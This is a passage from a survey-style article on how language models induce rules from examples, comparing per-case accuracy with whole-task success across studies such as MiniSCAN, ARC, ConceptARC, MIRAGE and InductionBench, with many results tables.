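| Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning | 53.9% | 75.2% | 13.4 |
| o4-mini | 36.3% | 37.4% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 35.8% | 60.8% | 13.7 |

Program size here is the total length of the text in the find-and-replace steps, and the true programs average 11.6. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved almost the same share of tasks but differed by 23 points in partial credit. Program size may explain this difference. Claude wrote long programs even when it could not solve the task, and these often did part of the job. Many of o4-mini's programs must have been very short, so they left most of the work undone when they failed. A small gap between partial credit and the share of tasks solved can therefore mean that a model made little attempt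 at the tasks it couldn't solve, not necessarily that it was better at finding rules.

Longer programs make the gap wider. In *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved only 24.9% of tasks that needed up to 20 steps, but its average reward was 0.84 on a scale where 1 means fully solved. Most steps change only a few of the 50 strings in a task, so a program with one bad step can still get most of the strings right. However, both studies score programs on examples that the model has seen, and a program that fits them all might still fail on new strings.

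### Where direct prediction does as well or better

MiniARC is the exception in GPT-4's results. Direct prediction got 33.1% of the hidden grids right and refinement 18.7%, although refinement solved 19 of the 130 tasks and direct prediction 18. The difference in per-case accuracy comes entirely from the tasks each method failed, where direct prediction got about 22% of the grids right and refinement about 5%.

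Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of these puzzles depend on visual patterns that GPT-4 could match more easily than describe. They had left out 19 puzzles that relied heavily on pattern matching and were hard to put into words. Direct prediction's advantage might have been larger with those puzzles included.

Less capable models also did relatively better without a written rule, at least on single cases. On List Functions, two of them reversed the ranking of the methods depending on the score:

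| Model | Direct: per-case | Direct: whole-task | Refinement: per-case | Refinement: whole-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.1% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.1% | 27.6% | 42.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 2 | 51.4% | 24.4% | 42.8% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.5% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |

For GPT-3.5, direct prediction was 13 points better on single cases, but refinement was 8 points better on whole tasks, so which method looks better depends on the score reported. For Llama 2, refinement was worse on both scores. Qiu and colleagues conclude that refinement works best with a model that can propose meaningful rules and keep track of a long prompt.

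Li and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in 2024, using the grid puzzles of ARC. They trained two copies of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 100,000 artificial puzzles. One copy learned to write Python programs and the other to output grids directly. To make the puzzles, the researchers wrote 100 programs by hand and had other language models vary and recombine them.

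On 400 test puzzles, with two tries at each, program writing solved 18.8% and direct prediction solved 15.3%. A combined system that tries program writing first and falls back on direct prediction solved 26.5%. Since the combined system can solve only puzzles that at least one of the methods solves, the two methods overlapped on at most about 7.5% of the puzzles, and direct prediction missed most of the puzzles that program writing solved.

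Two models trained separately will solve somewhat different puzzles by luck. To test whether luck could explain the result, Li and colleagues trained many copies from different random starting points. Two models tended to solve the same puzzles only if they used the same method. The puzzles must therefore have suited one method or the other. Programs did better on puzzles that required counting or combining several operations, and direct prediction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

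*Exactness at Inference* (2026) later attributed this division to how the two methods carry out a rule. A computer runs a program exactly, so one operation can build on the result of another without adding error, whereas a network that approximates each operation accumulates errors when it combines several. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' results, including their finding that direct prediction did especially well on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each involve a single concept.

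Li and colleagues' results differ from those of Devlin and colleagues, who had found program writing clearly better. They attribute the difference to the richer range of rules in their own puzzles. Devlin and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks favoured writing programs because their programming language was designed for that kind of text edit. The grid study provides little evidence about the gap between per-case accuracy and whole-task success, because most ARC puzzles have only one hidden case.

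It does show that program writing depends heavily on search. With more training data and 20,000 candidate programs per puzzle, program writing solved 38% of the puzzles. Direct prediction solved 43% after extra training on each puzzle's own examples. Together they solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. But in a version that used less compute and wrote only a few hundred programs per puzzle, program writing solved 14% and direct prediction solved 32%.

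About 9% of the programs that fit the observed examples still gave the wrong output for the hidden case. In about half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the programs that fit the examples were right, so a majority vote among them would have given the correct answer.

### What newer studies report

Qiu and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from June 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Somewhat newer models still depend on search. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) gave several models one try at writing a program for each ARC puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 20.75% and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. A much smaller open model, with 7 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4.1 when it could sample and revise many programs. *From Reasoning to Generalization* (2025) tested four models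 trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Methods that sampled repeatedly generally did better than those that generated a solution directly or refined one.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 report both per-case accuracy and whole-task success, and none of those discussed here does so for a current language model on hidden cases, though some come close. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) asks a model to find a logical rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Its scoring program computes both the share of trains that a rule classifies correctly and whether the rule classifies all of them correctly. But the main comparison of models uses only the share of tasks solved, and rules are scored on trains the model has already seen. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) applies Qiu and colleagues' refinement method to GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B in text games, where the main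 score is a success rate adjusted for efficiency.

In other studies, the test design makes the two scores identical. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 of the list functions that Rule and colleagues had tested on people. The system in the paper proposed 64 rules in English, condensed them to eight, and wrote and revised programs for each. It learned the functions about as well as the human participants, while GPT-4o did notably worse when it wrote a program directly from the examples.

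However, each trial had only one hidden case. In trials where another model judged that none of the English rules was correct, either before or after condensing, the final program still gave the right output 37% of the time. Some of these programs may have contained the right rule, because the programming stage could correct a faulty description. Others may have implemented a wrong rule that happened to work on that input. More hidden cases per trial would have helped distinguish the two.

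Papers on ARC also score puzzles differently. *DiARC* (2026) averages over a puzzle's hidden cases, whereas the official rules require all of them to be right. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) reports results under both methods, and they differ by only 0.3 points on the original ARC puzzles. The difference was much larger on ConceptARC, which has three hidden cases per puzzle. The paper's best model got 49.8% of the hidden grids right on the first try but solved only 28.1% of the puzzles.

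Deliège and colleagues use a vision model trained from scratch on grid puzzles. The model represents each puzzle as a list of 512 numbers, adjusts them until it reproduces the observed examples, and then uses them to draw the output for each hidden input, without writing a program. Deliège and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the correct answers are scattered over the puzzles. But the answers are less scattered than they would be if errors were independent, in which case the model would have solved only 12% of the puzzles. Under the beta model, the two scores correspond to a within-task correlation of about 0.4, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4 with written rules on List Functions.

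The model uses the same 512 numbers for all three hidden cases of a puzzle, so in some sense it has a single representation of the rule. But the network has to apply it anew to each input, and Deliège and colleagues point out that a model can identify a useful rule and still fail to carry it out perfectly. Reusing one representation makes success all-or-nothing only if something also applies it reliably, as a computer does with a program.

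## Why can a model get single cases right without having the rule?

GPT-4 translated most MiniSCAN commands correctly by direct prediction but never got a whole task right. Many of its correct answers must therefore have come from something less than the complete grammar. Researchers have proposed several sources for such answers, and more than one can contribute in the same model.

### Each answer is a separate computation

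In direct prediction, the model answers each hidden case in a separate query, so nothing makes it use the same rule throughout. In the list task from the opening section, it could return the first item for [8, 2] and the smallest item for [4, 9, 6]. Both answers would be right even though the model used no single rule. The inconsistency would show only if the model also returned the smallest item for a list such as [6, 1, 9, 5].

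A model may also be able to work out the rule and still not use it. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) tested models on linear functions, f(x) = ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers between −20 and 20. The model saw five input-output pairs, such as 9 → 167 and 4 → 67, and had to give the output for a new input, such as 15. Two points determine a straight line. Here the output rises by 100 when the input rises by 5, so a is 20, b is −13 and the answer is 287.

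GPT-4-turbo answered 30% of these questions correctly from the examples alone and 96% when given the true function. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked it to propose functions of the form ax + b and pick one, it chose the correct one very consistently. So it could have found the function for many of the questions it got wrong if the prompt had asked for it. Direct answering probably failed because the model had to find the function and do the arithmetic without writing out any steps.

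For GPT-3.5-turbo, the correlation between choosing the correct function and answering the same question correctly from examples was effectively zero (0.0013). The link was also weak in an artificial language of colour words modelled on MiniSCAN. In translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, there was a small positive correlation between getting a word's meaning right and translating the sentence well. A near-zero correlation is weaker evidence if a model rarely succeeds at one of the two tasks, because its scores on that task then vary little, but this problem doesn't affect the GPT-4-turbo result.

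### Answering from similar examples

A model that doesn't apply the rule can still base its answers on how often each answer occurs. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who choose each move about equally often but follow different rules. A model that only matched these frequencies would predict some of either player's moves correctly.

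In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue that similarity is a more powerful basis for getting single cases right. They propose that the model finds an observed example whose input is close to the new one and adjusts that example's output. To test this, they needed to control how close the examples were to the new input, so they wrote a program that generates rules from five operations on lists of digits.

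| Operation | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Add | [x, y, z] → [x, x + y, z] |
| Copy | [x, y, z] → [x, x, z] |
| Map | [x, y, z] → [x, ky + b, z], with fixed k and b |
| Pad | [x, y, z] → [x, c, c], with a fixed c |
| Swap | [x, y, z] → [z, y, x] |

For each rule, the program picks an operation at random, along with the positions it reads from and writes to. All other positions stay unchanged. The program then applies the rule to random lists of three, five or eight digits to make the observed examples, of which there are usually five. The same tasks also come as short stories (for example, about trading chairs for tables), as Python functions and as strings of letters.

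Li, Cao and colleagues asked two questions about each kind of task. One was to write down the rule, and the other was to give the output for a single new input. These are the results for lists:

| Model | Rule correct, 3 digits | Single case correct, 3 digits | Rule correct, 8 digits | Single case correct, 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
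| Claude 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

On three-digit lists, every model gave the right answer to a single case much more often than it stated the right rule. On eight-digit lists, the gap was smaller for GPT-4o and Claude and reversed for the other two models, perhaps because a single answer has eight positions that can be wrong.

The paper's main illustration uses the rule [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C] and the new input [3, 4, 7], for which the correct output is [11, 11, 7]. Suppose one of the observed examples is [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7]. Its input differs from the new one only in the middle digit, which is one lower. Copying its output would be wrong, but the model only has to infer from the other examples that the first two outputs rise with the middle digit, not that they are the sum of the last two inputs. "Add 7 to the middle digit and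 write the result twice, followed by the last digit" gives the right output for both [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7], but for [3, 4, 2] it gives [11, 11, 2] instead of [6, 6, 2].

To measure how much models depend on such neighbours, Li, Cao and colleagues varied the distance between the observed examples and the new input. They called an example near if each of its digits was within 1 of the corresponding digit in the new input, and far if every digit was more than 1 away. GPT-4o's accuracy on single cases, with five-digit lists and five examples, was as follows:

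| Observed examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All near | 0.84 |
| Close in some positions only | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.66 |
| All far | 0.49 |

Three near examples helped the model about as much as eight random ones (0.78 versus 0.76), even though near examples resemble one another and so should reveal less about the rule than varied ones.

But random examples are almost never near in this sense. Two random digits are within 1 of each other 28% of the time, so a random five-digit list is close to the new input in all five positions only about once in 600 cases. It is close in at least one position about 81% of the time, which explains why the second and third rows of the table are so similar. If models use neighbours in ordinary tests, they must mostly use examples that are close in only some positions. Such examples can be enough, since the output at a given position often depends on only one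 or two digits.

Similarity explains only part of this, because GPT-4o still got about half of the cases right with only far examples. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that models use rules when they have no near examples. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had to write a rule and apply it to cases they had answered correctly from far examples, they got about 74% of them right again. The paper reports no matching figure for near examples, so it is hard to tell whether the models used rules more with far examples than with near ones.

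In the last experiment, the researchers tested how far GPT-4o's success on a case extended. After each correct answer, they kept the same observed examples and tried five more inputs from the region around the case. With near examples, GPT-4o answered over 90% of inputs within distance 1 correctly. For [3, 4, 7], only 27 of the 1,000 three-digit lists are that close. Accuracy fell steadily as the region grew, in one setting to about 50% over all possible inputs. Success extended further when the observed examples were more spread out.

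Both per-case accuracy and whole-task success depend on which hidden cases the tester chooses. If all of these cases are similar to the observed examples, a model can get every one right with a method that fails on less similar ones.

### How much of the gap is real?

A rule counts as correct only if it is right for every input, while an answer has to be right for only one. Even a model that always wrote a rule and applied it would therefore score higher on single cases than on stating rules, because its wrong rules would sometimes give right answers. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that models are poor at reasoning by rules because they answer single cases without being able to state the rule, but a model that did reason by rules would also do this in some cases.

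To control for this difference in difficulty, the researchers took 100 tasks with three observed examples each, changed one example in each task so that it broke the rule, and measured how far each score fell.

| Model | Rule correct: before → after | Relative fall | Single case correct: before → after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 → 0.13 | 74% | 0.66 → 0.15 | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.37 → 0.07 | 81% | 0.65 → 0.22 | 66% |

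The researchers reason that if models often guessed the answers to single cases, scores on those cases would depend less on the examples. Scores on the two tasks fall by similar amounts, so the researchers conclude that the single-case task is no easier.

This shows that the models weren't guessing blindly, which was already unlikely because each answer had three digits to get right. But getting one answer right still requires less than finding the whole rule. Models also derive partly correct rules from the examples, so a corrupted example would damage a partly correct rule as much as a complete one.

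In a better test from the same paper, GPT-4o answered 200 questions in its usual way and 200 by writing a rule first and then applying it.

| Form of the task | Rule correct | Single case correct, answered directly | Single case correct, through a written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Stories | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Python functions | 0.33 to 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

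On lists, GPT-4o wrote the correct rule 46% of the time and got 56% of the answers right by applying its rules. The 10-point difference is roughly what wrong rules added by giving right answers in some cases. When GPT-4o answered directly, it was right 76% of the time, so another 20 points came from something other than the rules it could write down. It may well have relied on similarity to the observed examples. The story version of the task gave nearly the same result. With Python functions, answering directly was only 4 points better than applying the written rules, so the effect depends on the form of the task.

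Two further experiments are similarly hard to interpret. In one, the researchers added observed examples one at a time, and models usually got a single case right before they got the rule right. This would also happen if their early rules were partly correct. In the other, accuracy fell when the examples were lists but the question was a story. A model with an abstract rule should be able to apply it to the story, but it must translate between the two forms and can make mistakes there.

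Training can also reverse the gap between getting single cases right and stating the rule. With Python functions on five digits, Llama 3 8B got 28% of single cases right before fine-tuning and stated the correct rule for 16% of tasks. After fine-tuning on 8,000 samples of the same form, it got 80% of single cases right and stated the correct rule for 86% of tasks.

### Rules that are partly right

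Wrong rules can give many right answers, and how many depends on how they differ from the true rule. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) classified the wrong guesses that models make in a game based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing further triples. The rule was "any increasing sequence", but people tended to start with a narrower one, such as even numbers increasing by two.

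In the new version, the hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal". The model gets three items from a narrower category, such as three vertebrates. On each turn it gives its current guess and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the model answers whether each item fits the hidden rule. The first model has 20 turns to name the hidden rule. Another model then classifies each guess by its relation to the true rule.

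| Relation to "animal" | Example of a guess | Mistakes on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Animals | None |
| Narrower | Vertebrates | Leaves out the octopus |
| Wider | Living things | Includes the oak |
| Overlapping | Things that move by themselves | Leaves out the sponge, includes the car |
| Disjoint | Tools | Leaves out every animal, includes the hammer |

The game scores only whether the model names the right category. But one can calculate how a guess would do if the test were to classify new items one by one. It would be right about everything that belongs to both categories and everything that belongs to neither:

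**per-case accuracy = 1 − (share of items only in the guess) − (share of items only in the true rule)**

Suppose the rule is "animals" and half of the items are animals. If 5% of all items are animals that don't move by themselves and another 5% are machines that do, the guess "things that move by themselves" would have a per-case accuracy of 90%. Even the guess "tools", which has no items in common with "animals", would be right about bread and churches, because they are neither.

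Narrow guesses were the most common kind and made up more than half of the turns for almost every model. Overlapping guesses took up a larger share of the turns in failed games than in successful ones. The difference was 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat, the best player, and 22 for GPT-OSS-120B. Bertolazzi and colleagues take this to mean that failing models often found something similar to the rule but did not reach the rule itself.

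Some of those guesses were probably not very close, though. In 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games, at least one guess was about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". That rule overlaps with "animal" but would classify new items hardly better than chance. How many cases an overlapping rule gets right depends on the size of the overlap.

A guess that is too narrow can last a long time because the evidence keeps fitting it. If the guess is "vertebrates" and the model proposes three more vertebrates, it will be told that all three fit. Only an item outside the guess, such as an octopus, can show that the true rule is broader. The more a model relied on items that fitted its own guess, the less often it won (a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models). In most tests of rule induction the model can't choose its examples, but a narrow guess can still last if all the examples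 happen to fit it. The telephone numbers in the opening section are an example, because every observed country code had two digits.

### When the examples are sufficient

More varied telephone numbers would have exposed that mistake, which suggests that models lack the rule only because they see too few examples or the wrong ones. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models enough examples to identify the rule.

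Each task uses a rule that rewrites strings of letters, such as "a becomes b when it comes right after b". Each output letter depends on the current input letter and at most k − 1 neighbouring letters. These neighbours are input letters in one type of function and output letters in the other two. For functions this simple, mathematicians have proved that a known algorithm can recover the function from a limited set of examples, called a *characteristic sample*. If the function depends only on input letters, the sample consists of all strings up to length k. The prompt includes this sample, the type of function, the value of k and the alphabet. Only one function fits all of this information, so the endless exceptions described in the opening section are not possible.

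The model writes a list of rewriting rules, and the benchmark scores the list in three ways:

- *Recall* is the share of the true rules that appear in the model's list.
- *Precision* is the share of the model's rules that are true rules.
- *Compatibility* is 1 if the list gives the right output for every observed example, and 0 if it fails on any.

Suppose k is 2 and the true rules are "delete a after a" and "a becomes b after b". A model finds the first, misses the second and adds a false one, "delete b after b". Its recall and precision are both 50%.

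| Input | True output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a |
| b | b | b |
| aa | a | a |
| ab | ab | ab |
| ba | bb | ba |
| bb | bb | b |

A model with half of the rules gets four of the six strings right, for a per-case accuracy of 67%, but its compatibility is zero.

The next table gives results for functions with three rules, a four-letter alphabet and k = 4, where each output letter depends on input letters. The models saw twice as many examples as necessary, about 680 pairs.

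| Model | Recall | Precision | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73% | 60% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 3% | 0% |

There were only ten functions in each setting, so o3-mini's 10% is a single function. But that is far below its recall, and the gap was similar for the other two types of function, where o3-mini found about two thirds of the rules but had a compatibility of 10% and 30%. By the same arithmetic as for hidden cases, if o3-mini found each rule independently with a probability of 73%, it would find all three for 39% of the functions, and any false rules it added would lower the figure further.

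Beyond the necessary minimum, more examples made the results worse, and average compatibility fell steeply. In *MIRAGE*, by contrast, Li, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on single cases rose from 0.52 with three random examples to 0.66 with five and 0.76 with eight. A few extra examples supply information the model needs, but hundreds may be more than it can keep track of, even if they contain everything necessary. A shortage of evidence therefore cannot have been the only problem for the models tested. All of them date from early 2025 or before, and current models may cope much better.

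### Can longer reasoning make it worse?

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that models that reason step by step find rules less reliably than models that don't. They wrote transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack in which some rules were standard and others were invented. One invented chess rule, for example, let a piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models had to state the rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each statement matched the true rule.

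Most models got over 90% of the standard rules right. On one of the invented chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, and reasoning models scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues examined the reasoning behind the failures. The most common mistake was using arithmetic where it didn't apply, such as treating card suits as numbers, which accounted for 40–61% of the errors, depending on the game and model. In most of the other failures, the models generalised from too few examples or made up constraints that the transcript didn't support.

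The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. Each reasoning step removes part of the remaining error and adds some random error of its own. In simplified form, if *E* is the expected squared error after some number of steps, the next step changes it to

**E′ = rE + c**

where *r* is the fraction of the old error that remains and *c* is the new error. Jin and colleagues argue that the error first falls and then rises, so that there is a best length of reasoning. But this doesn't follow if all the steps are alike. With r = 0.5, c = 1 and a starting error of 10, the error goes to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on toward 2, and never rises again. A best length exists only if later steps are worse than earlier ones. That may well be true of models that build on their own mistakes, but the formula alone does not establish it.

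The comparison between models is also uneven. Three of the four reasoning models were small, two of them with 32 billion parameters, while the non-reasoning models were their developers' large general-purpose models. The fourth reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, was not small, but it also did badly on the invented rules.

But in *InductionBench*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini did far better than the other models. In the guessing game of Bertolazzi and colleagues, the best reasoning model won 75% of games and the best non-reasoning model won 41%. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worst, winning 12% and 21%. Together, the studies suggest that reasoning helps capable models in most settings and can mislead weaker ones. Jin and colleagues themselves raised the scores of reasoning models on the invented rules by giving them a fixed sequence of steps, a limit on length,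 and worked examples without arithmetic.

### Evidence from inside the models

All the experiments so far infer a model's method from its answers. Some researchers instead look for the method in the network's internal activity. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes a simple mechanism called an *induction head*. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the induction head predicts B. *Position* argues that such mechanisms can produce logically valid conclusions as a by-product, without logical reasoning.

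More elaborate answers can come from many shortcuts working together. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in language models and described their combined effect as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough methods that each help on some inputs. A large enough collection could get most cases right and still fail wherever no heuristic applies. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea to comparisons of quantities, with the caveat that a model may contain both heuristics and exact computation.

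The most direct evidence on copying versus rules comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*. They built a task with made-up words in which the two methods lead to different answers. The prompt defines an ending for each of four properties:

| Property | Ending |
|---|---|
| small | -il |
| big | -or |
| one | -um |
| many | -nak |

It then gives three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and leaves "big many wug" to be worked out. Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

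Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not determine the preference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. The researchers then blocked each model's access to particular words in the prompt as it answered. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending of the closest example changed the balance between the two answers about twice as much as blocking the requested property, "many". In models that preferred the correct answer, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking the ending. Models with similar-looking outputs can therefore depend on different parts of the prompt.

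Yang and colleagues also followed models through training. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested property became more influential than the closest example somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training text. The model began to choose the correct answer more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could reliably write it without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion. In another experiment, suppressing the parts of a network that favoured copying did not make it produce the correct answer. The ability to combine the endings had to develop separately. The task is easier than rule induction in one respect, because the prompt defines each ending and the model only has to put two of them together.

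*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) reports evidence that a model can carry out rule-like processing before this shows in its answers. In three families of models, a sequence of three stages (abstraction, induction and retrieval) was already working when the prompt had too few examples for high accuracy. Transferring internal activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%. On those tasks, the model seems to have had the machinery to follow the rule but too little input to activate it. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot represent the rule, as is a right answer that it has used one.

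A model's internal state may also be something between a rule and a set of remembered examples. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave small models lists of four words from one category, such as sports or birds. They could predict much of each list's effect on the model's internal state by averaging the representations of the four words, with more weight on features that often help identify what words have in common. The weights were the same for every list and also worked for categories not used to fit them. On this account, the model forms a weighted summary of the examples without comparing candidate rules, and this summary is enough to make new members of the category more likely than other words. Most of the categories were familiar, so the finding may not carry over to tasks like list functions, where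 the rule is an exact procedure.

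## Do the rules that models state match the answers they give?

A model can be asked to write down its rule as well as its answer, and the two can be graded separately. This takes less work than examining the network's internal activity. Each hidden case then has one of four results, depending on whether the rule is right and whether the answer is right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
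| **Right rule** | The model found the rule and applied it. | The model found the rule but misapplied it or misread the input. |
| **Wrong rule** | The wrong rule agrees with the true one on this input, or the answer came from something other than the stated rule. | The model didn't find the rule. |

Per-case accuracy gives full credit for the correct answers in the first column and none for the wrong answers in the second. It therefore overstates the rule-induction ability of a model that often gets answers right with wrong rules, and understates that of a model that finds the right rules but can't apply them.

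### Rules for grid puzzles

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) graded both the rules models stated and the answers they gave on ConceptARC, the set of simple grid puzzles on which Deliège and colleagues tested their vision model. ConceptARC has 160 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and each puzzle has three hidden grids. The researchers asked about each of the 480 hidden grids in a separate query, so a model could state a different rule for each grid in the same puzzle.

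The study tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw the grids either as images or as text that used a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and returned a rule in English and an output grid. In the main comparison, they could also run Python code.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An *intended* rule captures the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the observed examples but relies on some other pattern. An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples.

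In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. o3 stated this rule. Claude proposed finding the colours that occur least often, sorting them by number, and returning the second smallest (or the only one, if there is just one). Claude's rule fit the observed examples and gave the right output for the hidden case. Three invented rows show how it can succeed and fail:

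| Input row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 5, 8] | 5 | 5 |
| [4, 4, 7, 4, 4] | 7 | 7 |
| [5, 2, 8] | 2 | 5 |

If a row has three different colours in random order, Claude's rule gives the middle colour a third of the time. Because the numbers are arbitrary labels for the colours, recolouring the puzzle could make the rule fail.

With text input, o3 got 75.6% of the hidden grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got in an earlier study. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of grids:

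| o3's stated rule (text input) | Right grid | Wrong grid | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 35% |
| Not classifiable | 0 | 3 | 0% |

o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right (99 of 363), compared with about 7% for people. The unintended rules fit every observed example but produced the correct hidden grid only 55% of the time. If they had just been odd descriptions of the intended rule, they would have been correct about as often as the intended rules were.

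Many of these rules used the size of the colour numbers, or whether they were odd or even. Others described how each cell changes depending on its neighbours, where a person would talk about objects. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. In another puzzle, the examples left only two plausible outputs, so o3 could be right half the time by guessing. Unintended rules were most common for three-dimensional stacks of shapes, where they made up 71% of the rules that fit the examples, compared with an average of 30% over all concepts.

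Grading the rules also changes the comparison between models. Claude got 55.0% of the grids right, over 20 points less than o3, but it stated the intended rule just as often (57.5% of cases, against 57.3% for o3). About half of o3's lead came from correct grids for which it stated an unintended rule. Formatting explains a little more of the lead, since Claude's score rises to 59.2% if correct grids in the wrong format are counted.

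### How reliable is the comparison with people?

The researchers who designed ConceptARC provided the human rules, which they had collected only for correct grids. About 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving them out raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to 26%, almost the same as o3's share, but a vague or missing description is weak evidence of a wrong rule.

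People also saw the puzzles as images, so they could not have used the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. But o3 did no better with images, where 30% of its correct grids came with unintended or incorrect rules. The number coding therefore can't explain the whole difference, although o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers.

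Classifying the rules took some judgement. When four annotators independently classified 192 of them, pairs of annotators agreed on 85% on average. Each model's rule fell into the same class on all three attempts for only 54% to 56% of a sample of 48 hidden grids, although the overall share of each class stayed stable. The results therefore show how often a model gives each kind of rule, but they don't identify a fixed method for any one puzzle.

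The study tested models from 2025 on one benchmark, at low or medium reasoning effort. Newer models may state the intended rule more often. Preliminary experiments by the same team suggest that models also overfit to the number coding on the original ARC puzzles and their successor, ARC-AGI-2.

### Right rules with wrong answers

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

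| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, the main problem seems to have been perception. Models misjudged the size of a grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Access to Python, which let o3 use image-processing software, raised its accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%. Per-case accuracy therefore overstates how often o3 found the intended rule from text and understates how often it did so from images.

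In 2023, Qiu and colleagues found a more surprising case of right rules with wrong answers, using only text. They asked GPT-4, instead of a computer, to apply the rules it had reached by hypothesis refinement to the hidden inputs. Results got worse on every dataset, and whole-task success on MiniSCAN fell from 85% to almost zero.

MiniSCAN grammars are hard to apply because the rules act on one another's results. Suppose *dax* means RED, *lug* means BLUE, *fep* means "repeat the previous word three times" and *kiki* means "swap the two sides". The command *dax fep kiki lug* gives BLUE RED RED RED, but only if the model works out both sides before swapping them.

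Some of the fall comes from the strictness of the score. One mistranslated command out of ten is enough to fail a task. But two other models also got far fewer single commands right when they applied their own rules:

| Model and dataset | Per-case accuracy, computer applies the rule | Per-case accuracy, model applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MiniSCAN | 29.3% | 3.0% |
| Claude 2, MiniSCAN | 41.2% | 4.0% |
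| GPT-3.5, List Functions | 42.2% | 36.8% |
| Claude 2, List Functions | 42.8% | 36.0% |

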